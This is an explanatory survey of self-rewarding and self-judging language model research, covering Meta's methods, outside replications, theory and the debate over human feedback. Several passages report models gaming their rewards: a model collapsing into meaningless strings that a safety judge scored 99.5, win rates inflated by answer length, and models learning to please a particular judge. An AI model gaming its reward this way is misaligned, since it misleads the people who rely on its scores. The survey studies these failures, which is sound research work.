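| Rewritten answers, with the user's feedback | 52.0 | 35.2 |
| Reward model, without the persona | 47.9 | 77.0 |
| Reward model, with the persona | 51.3 | 77.9 |

Most of the gain came from training on rewritten or well-scored answers, whether or not the training used information from the user. Feedback and personas added 3.4 to 5.7 points on the test of personal preferences and less than one point on AlpacaEval.

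The users' messages were also too noisy to use alone. Without a reward model to filter out bad examples, the first method raised scores on the two kinds of evaluation by only 2.5 and 3.3 points, compared with 23.4 and 17.7 points with filtering. Some of the noise may have come from how the researchers prepared the data. To avoid training on OpenAI's output, they replaced ChatGPT's side of each conversation with answers from Llama, so a user's complaint could refer to a fault that the new answer didn't have.

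Jin and colleagues also reported that average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. In that experiment, simulated users pointed out which step of a solution was wrong, based on errors that human annotators had already marked.

### Judging text during pretraining

All of these methods begin after pretraining, when a model has already learned any errors and abuse in its training text. In January 2026 the group moved the judge into pretraining. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) call this method self-improving pretraining in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*.

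The new model reads the beginning of a document and writes the next 128 tokens itself, usually several times, instead of learning each next token from the document. A stronger model that has finished its training can rewrite the document's continuation to make it better or safer, and can judge which of the available continuations is best. DPO trains the new model to prefer the best one to the worst. Early in training, the judge mostly picks the original text or the rewrite, because the new model writes badly. As the new model improves, the judge picks its continuations more often.

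This scheme keeps unsafe documents in the training data but trains the model to continue them safely. Deleting them would leave the model with no practice in handling such text.

Tan and colleagues mainly tested the method by continuing the pretraining of a small Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion parameters. They trained it separately for three goals:

- For quality, the judge preferred the trained model's text to the starting model's in 86.3% of comparisons.
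- For factual accuracy, the average score on five tests rose from 42.3 to 57.6.
- For safety, the average score on five tests rose from 76.9 to 91.1.

The researchers achieved all of these headline results without the rewrites. The quality and accuracy experiments used only a judge, and the best safety result came from comparing the original text with 16 continuations by the model. Adding rewrites to that comparison lowered the safety score to 88.9. Rewrites were more useful when the researchers trained a model from scratch, because at first the model couldn't produce anything worth rewarding.

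The quality and accuracy results also need some caution, because OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B supplied the rewards and then judged most of the tests. The model could have learned to write answers that this judge scores highly. However, its average on multiple-choice benchmarks, which don't depend on a judge, rose from 47.6 to 50.8 after the quality training. The safety experiment used a different judge for training, a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

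A single score can mislead. In one failed experiment, the researchers trained the model on its own continuations without a judge, and its safety score rose to 99.5, the highest in that set of experiments. The model had collapsed into producing meaningless strings of words and symbols, which counted as safe.

"Self-improving" has a looser meaning here than it did in 2024, because a finished model helps to train the next one. In these experiments, the finished model was also much larger than the one it helped to train.

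A later version of the paper adds a stage between pretraining and chat training. A teacher model inserts short passages of reasoning into ordinary documents, and the student model learns to write such passages and then to use them to predict what comes next. With this stage, an 8B Llama 3 model averaged 38% on five reasoning benchmarks after final reinforcement learning, compared with 12% without the added stage. Meta's *Thinking Mid-training* describes this as a 3.2-fold improvement. Extra training on the same kind of text without the added reasoning brought the average to 16%.

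The enlarged paper also returns to the original idea of a model that judges itself. After answering, the model writes an assessment of its answer and a verdict, which the researchers call "post-thinking". In the safety experiments, it learns to give these verdicts by imitating a teacher. In the mathematics experiments, it eventually writes its own, and a program checks them. The model gets a reward of 1 if it correctly judges whether its solution is right, 0 if it is mistaken, and −0.1 if it gives no verdict.

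The program provides the outside check that meta-rewarding lacked, and the resulting self-judgements are useful. When the 8B model wrote eight solutions to a problem and used its own verdicts to pick one, its accuracy was 2.0 to 8.6 points higher than the average of the eight, depending on the benchmark. A simple majority vote, which needs no judge, is a fairer comparison. Weighting the votes by the model's verdicts improved on it by 0.7 to 2.6 points.

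A self-judge could still end up giving almost everything the same verdict. In the safety experiments, the model's answers soon became mostly safe, so nearly all the verdicts it was learning from were "safe". It then labelled fewer than 10% of the examples as unsafe on a test set where half were. Tan and colleagues prevented this by training the model's judging only on pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, and the resulting judge was about 86% accurate. The meta-judge of 2024 had become similarly one-sided, but the researchers in that experiment had no outside labels to balance its training.

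### Weston and Foerster on keeping people involved

In December 2025, Jason Weston, senior author of *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, took a position that seems at odds with much of this work. Weston and Foerster (2025) argue in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* that researchers should stop aiming for AI that improves itself without people. They propose "co-improvement", in which AI systems and human researchers do AI research together and each makes the other more capable.

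Their first argument is that people and AI working together should find the next breakthrough sooner than either would separately. Past breakthroughs usually combined new data with a new method, as when researchers collected human comparisons and developed RLHF to use them. Finding those combinations took people years of work and many dead ends. AI can't yet do all of this alone, but it is strong in the areas where people are weak.

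AI systems already help with research, mainly by writing code and text. Weston and Foerster argue that AI became good at programming because developers worked on that skill directly. They want developers to put the same effort into research collaboration, with benchmarks and training data for choosing problems, designing experiments and analysing errors.

Their other argument is about safety. An autonomous system could pursue a badly specified goal or serve someone who wants to misuse it. People who take part in every step have more chances to notice a problem and change direction. Weston and Foerster note that even supporters of autonomous learning from experience admit it gives people fewer chances to intervene.

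The paper lists self-rewarding models among the main forms of self-improvement and identifies two unsolved problems: keeping the models' values aligned with people's, and establishing whether their judgements are reliable. The 2024 experiments left both open. Weston and Foerster want to keep researchers in the loop, but they do not call for a return to paid annotators, and they describe model judges as a standard part of building advanced AI. Weston also co-wrote the paper on self-improving pretraining, which appeared a month later. Letting a model grade millions of answers is consistent with objecting to letting it decide what to study.

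Weston and Foerster expect successful co-improvement to eventually produce a superintelligent system that can improve itself. They claim that people will by then have had more influence over what it becomes.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied within days in his newsletter, *Import AI 437*. He called co-improvement "a sensible goal which may be hard to achieve" and described the paper as aspirational and earnest (Clark, 2025). Weston and Foerster themselves predict that AI will overtake people in more and more areas, which is one reason for doubt. The argument from speed holds only while human researchers still contribute something that AI can't do as well. After that, they would slow the work down, and a company that kept them involved for safety could fall behind one that didn't. Weston and Foerster don't explain what would persuade competing companies to keep them involved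 anyway.

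## Outside tests of self-rewarding, 2024 to 2026

Weston and Foerster listed the reliability of a model's own judgments as one of the unsolved problems of self-improvement. By the time they wrote, several groups outside Meta had tried self-rewarding on other models. Some got large gains, some got longer answers that were no better, and in one experiment the model lost much of its ability.

### Repeating the method on other models

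Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained five models with the 2024 method and with their own modified version of it. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 answers and 1,871 judging examples, then ran four rounds of the 2024 method. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent, for each method's best round.

| Model | After fine-tuning | Self-rewarding | Modified method |
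|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.99 | 3.37 | 3.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.73 | 19.92 | 27.94 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.45 | 21.53 | 34.01 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.72 | 25.48 | 30.58 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.96 | 35.57 | 38.70 |

These results support the main claim Yuan and colleagues made in 2024, that a model's win rate can rise over several rounds of training on its own scores. The win rates here are also corrected for length, unlike those in the 2024 paper. The smallest model hardly improved, so the method seems to need a fairly capable starting model.

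The test is not fully independent, however, because GPT-4o both wrote the judgments in the seed data and judged the answers on AlpacaEval. The models may have learned what GPT-4o favors along with the task. In the original experiment, a fine-tuned Llama 2 wrote the seed judgments.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found a much smaller gain with a 7B Mistral model. Its length-controlled win rate was 10.65% before self-rewarding and 10.74% after three rounds. The two groups used different seed data, prompts and training settings, and any of these could explain the difference.

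Zhou and colleagues also started from Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had already been through chat training:

| Round | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Average length in characters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 16.14 | 23.52 | 1,549 |
| 1 | 26.09 | 26.74 | 1,916 |
| 2 | 27.20 | 24.82 | 2,446 |
| 3 | 28.44 | 24.01 | 2,871 |

The ordinary win rate rose by 12.3 points over three rounds, slightly more than in the first two self-rewarding rounds of 2024. Almost none of that gain remained after correcting for length. The length-corrected win rate rose by about three points in the first round, then lost most of that gain in the next two, while the ordinary win rate kept rising.

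### Unreliable scores

A model trained with DPO can rank answers in two ways. It can write a judgment, as in the 2024 method. Its probabilities also imply a ranking, since under DPO an answer ranks higher the more its probability has risen relative to the reference model. If training on self-made comparisons works, the two rankings should largely agree.

Zhou and colleagues found that they disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs in every round, about as often as they would by chance. On RewardBench, the written judgments of the model built on pretrained Mistral were right only about 50% of the time, and those of the Instruct version about 60%, excluding ties. The weaker model was therefore choosing roughly at random, which would explain why it learned so little from its choices.

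Their remedy, called self-consistent internal rewards (SCIR), ranks each pair both ways during training and uses it for DPO only if the rankings agree. A further loss brings the two rankings closer when at least one is confident. With SCIR, the length-controlled win rate rose from 10.81% to 24.92% for the weaker model and from 22.06% to 35.02% for the Instruct version. Training the weaker model with an outside reward model, Skywork, raised its win rate only to 15.91%.

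SCIR also changed how the judge worked. It compared two answers directly instead of scoring them one at a time, evaluated each pair in both orders under two different prompts, and in later rounds had a penalty for favouring length. When the researchers left out either the agreement filter or the extra loss in the last round, the result fell by 2.2 to 2.5 points. Both therefore helped, but most of the 14-point gain remains unexplained.

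*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) tested an earlier remedy, which compared the model with a previous version of itself. The experiments used Llama 2 and Llama 3 models of about 7 billion parameters. When models of this size judged answers in writing, performance fell in the first round, so the main experiments ranked answers by the change in their probability instead. Those results therefore test only a variant of Meta's 2024 method.

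In each round the model wrote five answers to a prompt and ranked them, and the previous round's model ranked the same five. The consistency rate, C, is the share of pairs that both models put in the same order. Five answers make ten pairs, so if the models agree on eight, C is 0.8. The researchers averaged C over all the prompts and used it to weight the loss:

loss = C × DPO loss(chosen, rejected) + (1 − C) × DPO loss(rejected, chosen)

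With ordinary DPO, the loss always falls further as the model separates the two answers more. Here the loss is lowest when the model's implied probability of preferring the chosen answer equals C. If C is 0.8, the loss is lowest at 80% confidence. If C is 0.5, which means the rankings are no more alike than two random ones, the loss is lowest when the model doesn't separate the answers at all.

The tests were five sets of science, common sense and mathematics questions with known answers. The table shows average accuracy in percent. Every row except the first gives results after two rounds of training.

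| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fine-tuning only | 49.35 | 80.24 |
| Self-rewarding | 40.08 | 80.71 |
| Weighted loss with a fixed C | 49.95 | 81.29 |
| CREAM, with a measured C | 50.51 | 83.37 |
| Outside reward model and known answers | 59.35 | 82.12 |

Ordinary self-rewarding lowered Llama 2's score by more than nine points. CREAM prevented this loss, but the resulting model scored only about one point higher than the model with no self-rewarding. Most of the improvement over ordinary self-rewarding didn't depend on measuring consistency, since a fixed C, which the researchers chose by trying several values, did nearly as well. Llama 2 apparently needed lower confidence in every label. Llama 3 gained more from the measured consistency rate and scored higher than the version trained with outside rewards.

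Consistent rankings also aren't necessarily accurate. With ordinary self-rewarding, successive versions of Llama 3 put only 39% and then 46% of pairs in the same order. CREAM raised these figures to 73% and 92%, but its rankings were still right no more than about 70% of the time. Llama 2 scored almost nine points higher with a better source of rewards than with CREAM.

### Answers that grow alike

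The meta-rewarding researchers blamed the shrinking gains of self-rewarding on a judge that had stopped improving. Wang, Wang and colleagues proposed instead that the gap in quality between chosen and rejected answers narrows, because the worst sampled answers improve as the model does and reinforcement learning tends to make the answers less varied. When GPT-4o-mini scored the pairs from Llama 3.1 8B, the gap shrank over four rounds to about a ninth of its original size.

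DPO learns from this contrast. Each update moves the model's weights in a direction given by

gradient of log π(chosen) − gradient of log π(rejected)

where each gradient is the change in the weights that would make that answer more probable. If both answers give the same advice in nearly the same words, the two gradients are nearly equal and the subtraction leaves little. The paper proves that the difference can't exceed a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the answers.

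The researchers call the outcome a collapse of training, which overstates their results. The 8B model's ordinary win rate after each round was 11.0%, 15.7%, 17.1% and 19.7%, so it was still improving in the fourth. The later gains were smaller, though, as they had been in the 2024 experiments.

The modified method takes its rejected answers from the past and its chosen answers, in a sense, from the future:

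1. The current model and the original fine-tuned model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model scores all 14.
2. The current model's best answer becomes the chosen one. The lowest-scoring of the 14 becomes the rejected one.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary model, which writes seven more answers.
4. If the current model scores one of those above the chosen answer, it takes that answer's place.
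5. DPO trains the current model again, on the improved pairs, and the temporary model is no longer needed.

Each round of the full method trains two models, so the researchers compared two rounds of it with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. For Llama 3.1 8B, the full method had a win rate of 29.4%, against 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding. Most of the improvement came from the old rejected answers, since four rounds with those alone, and no temporary model, reached 29.1%. The full method's lead over that version was clearer after correcting for length (27.9% against 25.7%).

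Because the model still judged its own answers, this is good evidence that the judge was not the only thing limiting self-rewarding. The judge also mattered, since when Auto-J, a separate judge model, did the scoring instead, its 6B version did about as well as self-judging and its 13B version did better, with both ways of choosing pairs. For Llama 3.1 70B, however, old answers and a temporary model added only three points to the score from ordinary self-rewarding.

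### Mathematics

Self-rewarding had done little to improve models' mathematics in 2024. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) attributed this to having the model give each whole solution a single score. A long solution can contain nine good steps and one fatal error, and it isn't obvious how many points out of five it deserves.

In one test, GPT-4o evaluated mathematical work and agreed with people 88% of the time when choosing between two versions of a single step, but 32% of the time when scoring whole solutions. The gap is partly due to the tasks themselves, because a random guess between two options is right half the time and a randomly guessed score is right less often. But GPT-4o was also less consistent when scoring solutions (72%) than when comparing steps (84%).

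In their method, the model writes six candidates for the next step of a solution and compares them with one another. The candidate with the most wins becomes the next step and forms a preference pair with the candidate with the fewest wins. DPO then trains the model on these pairs of steps instead of pairs of solutions. If all the candidates tie, the model goes back one step.

The researchers tried this on two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math, a model already specialized in mathematics. After three rounds, the 72B version's average score on six benchmarks had risen from 55.9% to 60.6%, whereas with ordinary self-rewarding it had fallen from 57.1% to 55.8%.

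Two of the benchmarks distort these averages. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions and AMC 2023 only 40, but each counts as much as the others. All of the decline under ordinary self-rewarding comes from three questions on those two tests, and eight questions account for about four-fifths of the step-by-step method's gain. The averages for the other four benchmarks are steadier:

| Model and method | Before self-rewarding (%) | After three rounds (%) |
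|---|---:|---:|
| 7B, whole solutions | 64.1 | 65.0 |
| 7B, single steps | 64.0 | 66.5 |
| 72B, whole solutions | 69.6 | 69.8 |
| 72B, single steps | 69.3 | 70.6 |

Judging single steps still comes out ahead, but by one or two points, and ordinary self-rewarding looks ineffective rather than harmful.

The model also had a good deal of outside help before the rounds began. OpenAI's o1 divided almost 29,000 solutions into steps. To make the judging examples, the researchers trained a separate reward model on steps already marked right or wrong. They used it to find good and bad steps, and kept the pairs on which o1 agreed. The rounds used only 2,400 questions, with no answer key.

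### Producing answers and checking them

Self-rewarding can work only if a model recognizes better answers than it normally writes. Zhang and colleagues' experiment gives a rough measure of that gap. They had the 72B model solve problems again, writing six candidates for every step and continuing from the one it judged best. This raised its average score across six benchmarks from 55.9% to 58.2% before the self-rewarding rounds, and from 60.6% to 62.4% after them. The model could therefore check its work somewhat better than it could produce it, and this was still true after training. The gains were small, though, and before the rounds the extra checking slightly lowered the score on two of the benchmarks.

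The 2024 paper also claimed that a model becomes a better judge as it learns to write better answers. This claim has held up less well. On 500 test pairs of mathematical steps, the 72B model's accuracy rose from 73.4% to 95.6% after it trained on the judging examples, and was unchanged after three rounds of self-rewarding. The 7B model's accuracy rose from 57.2% to 92.8%, then fell to 92.2%. Training on the judging examples had left little room for improvement, and the test pairs came from the same process as those examples. Even so, as in the original experiment, most of the improvement came from the judging examples.

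Outside labels, by contrast, can improve a judge considerably. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, trained a 32B Qwen model on 40,000 examples. GPT-4o judged answers whose correct ranking the researchers already knew, and the model learned to imitate the judgments that matched that ranking. On the harder cases, where GPT-4o had failed, the model wrote its own judgments and was trained with DPO to prefer the correct ones. It scored 92.7% on RewardBench, compared with 87.0% for the standard chat version of the same model. The researchers also found that its verdicts were better than GPT-4o's for training one of their own chat models.

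### What the theory proves

In January 2026 a mathematical account appeared. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, present what they call the first rigorous guarantees for the method. The guarantees concern a simplified version in which the model writes no judgments. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it:

r(x,y) = log π(y|x)

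DPO is derived from a formula for the best model under a given reward. With this reward and β set to 1, an ideal round squares every probability and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If a model assigns three answers probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, one ideal round changes them to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and a second changes them to 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. Each round raises the probability of the answer that was most likely at the start. This is an improvement if that answer is right, but if the right answer started at 0.30, two rounds cut its probability by almost two-thirds.

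The theorem shows that something like this still happens when the model learns from a limited sample of pairs. It rests on three main assumptions:

- The ideal model for each round is among those that training could produce.
- For every prompt, in every round, the model gives its favourite answer a probability of at least c.
- The favourite is always ahead of the runner-up by a fixed margin, γ, in log-probability.

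Leaving out constants and logarithms, the chance that the final model gives its own favourite answer a probability of 1 − δ or less is then at most

1/(γδ√n) × [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

n is the number of pairs in each round, and T is the number of rounds. κ₀ is the average, over all prompts, of 1 divided by the probability the starting model gives its most likely answer, so a higher κ₀ means a more uncertain model. If that probability were 0.01 for every prompt, κ₀ would be 100.

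Only the last term depends on κ₀, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor start, which a single round may be unable to do. But c applies to the starting model too, so κ₀ is at most 1/c, and the shrinking term is never larger than the 1/√c beside it. For a given n and c, extra rounds can therefore at most halve the bound.

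The bound is also of little use for answers of ordinary length. If each of 250 tokens in the favourite answer has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about four in a trillion. Even with γδ as high as 1, n would have to be in the hundreds of billions before the bound fell below 100%, whereas the self-rewarding experiments used a few thousand pairs per round.

The larger limitation is that the theorem guarantees that the model settles on its most probable answers, but not that those answers are true, useful or what people would choose. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds aim at internal agreement, not at an outside preference. They defend the simplified reward by citing experiments in which similar rewards improved reasoning, which may well happen where a model's most probable answer is usually correct. The 2024 method used written scores, which can favour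 an answer the model rarely produces, and the proof does not show that those scores are accurate or that they improve.

### Safety and research proposals

Yuan and colleagues had hoped that a self-rewarding model could also learn to judge safety, but later experiments did little to test this. The main results of *CREAM*, SCIR and the temporal and step-by-step methods cover helpfulness, knowledge, programming and mathematics, but not how the trained models answer dangerous requests. Zhou and colleagues included RewardBench's safety pairs when they measured judging, but only as part of an average. Wang, Wang and colleagues reused the five-point scoring prompt from 2024, which has no criterion for safety.

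AI safety research has no answer key. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could tell which of two proposals for such research was better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

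The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers in 60% of pairs. The estimate for another human researcher is 77%, based on one person's score for each proposal, though the two scores in a pair often came from different people. When a single researcher outside the original discussion had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, but there were only 50 such pairs.

With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so even Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from luck. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the best models at practical tasks, scored close to 50%. Almost all the models were within two standard deviations of chance, and the test had too few pairs to rank them.

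The models may be capable of more than the test showed. Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when both proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how closely each proposal fitted that question. In a discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that the people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable 5 had done little reasoning and could not search the web.

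The human labels also needed a lot of work. Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Discussing them and keeping only the confident judgments raised agreement to 68%, and dropping the close pairs raised it to 77%. Some early disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

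## Why the research group changed course

In January 2024 Yuan and colleagues gave two reasons for replacing human comparisons with the model's own judgments. The first was that "future models require superhuman feedback", and a reward model trained on human preferences may be limited by human performance. The second was that a frozen reward model can't improve while the chat model is training. By the July conference, they had dropped the second reason and argued instead that reward models need more human preference data to improve.

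The later paper *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* combined the two motives. Its abstract states that models are rapidly surpassing human knowledge in many domains and that human data is costly. In their conference talk, Yuan and colleagues said that as models improve, it becomes "harder and harder for humans to process" their answers, especially long ones that require expertise.

The research group gave three reasons for the change: human ability could limit a model trained on human labels, labels were expensive, and good answers were hard to judge. Two other explanations are mostly inferred: that new techniques had made the experiment much easier by late 2023, and that a research laboratory had a different job from a product division.

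### A ceiling on human judgment

The argument for a ceiling depends on the difference between random mistakes and shared ones. If each annotator has a 70% chance of picking the better answer, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three will be right 78% of the time. More annotators would raise that further. But if a medical answer contains a subtle error and sounds more confident than the correct one, each annotator might have only a 30% chance of picking the correct answer. A majority of three would then be right 22% of the time, and more annotators would lower that further. A reward model trained on these labels would learn to favour the confident tone, and the chat model would become more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

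In a 2025 lecture at Berkeley, Weston argued that language models were already better than most human labellers, so improving them required better labels, according to a student's notes, *Learning to self Improve & reason with llms* (2025). Specialists may still be able to judge what an average annotator can't, so better labels don't necessarily require superhuman feedback. Meta later turned to physicians for Muse Spark's health data.

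Touvron and colleagues had been more optimistic about annotators in 2023, when they argued that people can judge writing that is better than their own. That September, in Super Data Science Podcast's *SDS 713* (2023), Thomas Scialom, who led the Llama 2 work, said that training on annotators' choices can make a model "even better than the best annotator you have". When Llama 2 came out, Lambert called its paper the first to claim that RLHF fundamentally raises the ceiling on a model's performance. Other groups had tended to present RLHF as a tool for style or safety.

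Scialom's team acted on this distinction between writing and judging. Scialom told the Latent Space podcast that the team started Llama 3's post-training with answers generated by Llama 2 instead of commissioning new ones, because he expected people to write worse answers. But the team kept paying people to compare answers.

The two positions can both be true. Touvron and colleagues argued that people can judge answers better than they can write them, while Yuan and colleagues argued that human feedback has a limit. The phrase "human performance level" in the self-rewarding abstract blurs the difference between judging and writing.

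Yuan and colleagues point out that another method, SPIN, stops being useful once the model writes as well as people do, because it always treats a human-written answer as the better one in a pair. When people instead choose between two of the model's answers, training can continue past that point, until they no longer pick the better answer more often than chance.

The argument therefore depends on whether models had reached that limit by 2024, and on which tasks. Scialom's examples don't settle this. His favourite was a haiku, and judging a haiku is largely a matter of taste. In his medical example, doctors made the comparisons.

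### Whether the 2024 experiments tested the ceiling

The self-rewarding experiments didn't show that a model could judge responses better than people, mainly because they had no way to measure this. Yuan and colleagues' accuracy test counted human rankings as correct. If those rankings were right 90% of the time, a perfect judge would score 90%, while a judge that copied every human mistake would score 100%.

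Using GPT-4 to score most of the answers doesn't solve this problem. A higher win rate shows that GPT-4 chose the answers more often, and it may make some of the same errors as people. Touvron and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with annotators less often than Meta's reward models did on Meta's comparisons. That result also treats the annotators' choices as correct, so it doesn't show which judge was better in any absolute sense.

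The self-rewarding models were also too weak to have reached the limits of human judgment. M3 lost about four out of five comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval. Mistral Medium and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 both scored slightly higher than M3 after training on proprietary alignment data, which Yuan and colleagues noted typically involves large numbers of annotations. If models trained this way could do better, the limits of human judgment probably weren't holding back Llama 2 70B.

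Yuan and colleagues trained M2 and M3 on 10,906 pairs that the models had judged, but didn't train another version on the same number of new pairs judged by people. The results therefore show that self-judged pairs were useful, but not that they were better than human-judged ones.

The paper also claims, more modestly, that self-rewarding could produce a better reward model than the original human-written seed data alone. The experiments did address this, and the small rise in accuracy after M1 gives it some support. But a reward model can be better than one trained on a few thousand examples without being better than people. The Decoder reported that the researchers said their work overcame the human bottleneck, but in their abstract they say only that such a bottleneck may exist.

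A proper test would use problems whose answers can be checked but which annotators often judge wrongly. Researchers would train one copy of a model on the annotators' choices and another on its own judgments, then score both against the known answers to see which had improved more. If Yuan and colleagues were right, the first copy would stop improving where the annotators stopped being reliable, while the second would continue to improve.

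The closest evidence from 2024 on whether human judgment puts a ceiling on models comes from mathematics, where self-rewarding helped little and the group soon turned to answer keys. School mathematics is well within human ability, though, so this shows a weakness in the model's judging rather than a limit on human judgment. Later judges such as J1 became better at recognizing correct answers but barely better at predicting people's votes. A judge can therefore improve at the first skill with little gain in the second, as the ceiling argument requires, but J1 learned from pairs in which the better answer was already known or very likely.

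### Cost and delay

Human comparisons are most useful when they compare the current model's answers, so a developer needs new ones for each version. In his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes a small contract for this data as costing about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. Buyers can expect to discard more of the early batches than of later ones, and hope to see the data improve their model by the fourth or fifth week. If the training system isn't ready, the data can become outdated before anyone uses it.

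Postponing the work isn't easy either. Vendors schedule their annotators weeks or months ahead, especially for mathematics and code, and may prioritize larger customers. In his 2023 post, Lambert guessed that RLHF like Llama 2's needed at least six to ten people, partly to manage contracts and outside companies, whereas the self-rewarding paper had seven authors in total.

If money and delay were the deciding factors, small teams would have given up human labels first, while rich companies kept buying them. Lambert describes roughly this pattern, in which many teams new to RLHF use AI feedback or ready-made reward models, while leading laboratories still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage.

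Scialom had faced the same problem as a doctoral student. He told Latent Space that academics couldn't pay for annotation as OpenAI had, so he worked on simulating the human with a model. At Meta he had millions of dollars to spend, but cost still influenced the kind of data he chose. He said on the Super Data Science Podcast that with an infinite budget he might have preferred written answers, but that comparing two answers "takes way less time". Comparisons were the cheaper option in 2023, and the self-rewarding researchers later looked for something that needed even less human work.

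The saving from a model judge depends heavily on the price used. jmamath takes $0.67 per human comparison from work by Lee and colleagues and, in the post's title, promises an elevenfold cost reduction from AI feedback. Together these figures imply about six cents per model judgment. The table applies different prices to the 1,418,091 comparisons in Llama 2's dataset.

| Basis for the price | Price per comparison | Cost of the whole dataset |
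|---|---:|---:|
| Human, jmamath's lower figure | $0.30 | $425,000 |
| Human, from Lee and colleagues | $0.67 | $950,000 |
| Human, from Lambert's later estimate for Llama 2 | $4.23 to $7.05 | $6 million to $10 million |
| Model, one judgment at an eleventh of $0.67 | $0.06 | $86,000 |

On these figures, replacing each human choice with one model judgment would save between about $340,000 and $10 million.

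But self-rewarding needed many more judgments than this. With about 20,000 prompts, four answers to each and three scores per answer, the two rounds required 240,000 judgments and produced 10,906 pairs. That is 22 judgments per pair, or $1.34 at six cents each, twice the $0.67 price of a human comparison. At that rate, a dataset the size of Llama 2's would cost about $1.9 million. A single round of meta-rewarding with judge training, which takes more than 900,000 judgments and comparisons, would cost over $50,000.

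These are only rough equivalents, because Meta could run its own model and hardware, and its computing time may have had a quite different price. Self-rewarding wasn't necessarily cheaper than the cheapest human labelling. Its clearer advantage was that the researchers could judge a new model's answers at once, without arranging a contract or waiting for labels.

Cost also doesn't explain why Yuan and colleagues began with public data from Open Assistant when Meta had already paid for 1.4 million comparisons. They may not have had access to Meta's comparisons, which were of old Llama 2-Chat answers and would have been a poor match for a new model. They reported no costs and didn't claim to have saved money. Cost was probably a good reason to avoid new labels, but it doesn't explain their interest in a judge that improves.

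### Two good answers

As a chat model improves, its answers often become harder to tell apart, and each comparison teaches a reward model less. Information theory gives a simple way to measure this. If either answer is equally likely to be better, and an annotator picks the better one with probability p, the choice provides

information = 1 + p · log₂(p) + (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

measured in bits. A choice that is always right provides one bit, and a coin toss provides none. At 80% accuracy a choice provides 0.28 bits, and at 55% it provides only 0.007. A developer would then need almost 40 close comparisons to learn as much as from one clear comparison, although a close pair takes at least as long to read.

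Those two percentages are roughly how often Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on the clearest and the closest pairs. They measure the reward model's accuracy, not the annotators', so they don't show that the labels lost this much information. The problem was still real, because close pairs were becoming more common.

Touvron and colleagues found that Llama 2's reward models were still improving as Meta collected more human labels. A year later, after Meta had collected more comparisons for Llama 3, Scialom told Latent Space that the gains were "not plateauing yet". Each additional label may have helped less than the one before, but more labels still improved the models, so Meta probably didn't move away from them because they had stopped helping.

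A model judge also does not make two similar answers more different. Fewer prompts produced a usable pair in the second self-rewarding round than in the first, and Wang, Wang and colleagues later saw the gap between answers narrow in other models too. Yuan and colleagues widened the gap by pairing the best and worst of four answers, but they could have done that with a fixed reward model trained on human comparisons, as Xu and colleagues had in 2023.

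When two answers are hard to separate because they give the same advice in slightly different words, it makes little difference which one an annotator prefers. The choice is important when one answer contains an error that only a specialist would notice, and an ordinary annotator may choose wrongly. Yuan and colleagues' remark about long answers that require expertise concerns this second kind of case, where the problem is more the limits of human judgment than a lack of information. Reading more carefully might help annotators with long answers, but it wouldn't give them the expertise they lack.

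### New techniques and a suitable model

The idea of replacing human feedback with a model's predated 2024. Anthropic had published constitutional AI in December 2022, and Scialom had worked on a synthetic judge before joining Meta. By the end of 2023, a small group could try the idea more easily, because DPO had appeared in May and Llama 2 70B in July, and using GPT-4 as a judge had become common.

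Yuan and colleagues came close to describing this sequence in their talk. They first observed that models keep improving if they receive good judgments, citing Llama 2 as an example, and that language models can provide good judgments, as GPT-4 had in evaluations. They then proposed combining the two. On this account, Llama 2's success with repeated human feedback encouraged the self-rewarding work.

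DPO mattered because it separated judging from training. Lee and colleagues had tried using a language model directly as the judge during reinforcement learning, and reported that this took a lot of computation, since every new answer had to be judged during training. With iterative DPO, the model could write and judge a whole batch of answers before training on them, which Yuan and colleagues describe as requiring relatively little computation.

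Other groups tried similar methods at about the same time, as we would expect if new techniques prompted the change. Yuan and colleagues cite SPIN as a recent example of repeated DPO-like training without a reward model, along with several other 2023 projects in which models judged or selected training data. The timing therefore makes Meta's change look more like part of a wider movement than a sudden loss of faith in human labels.

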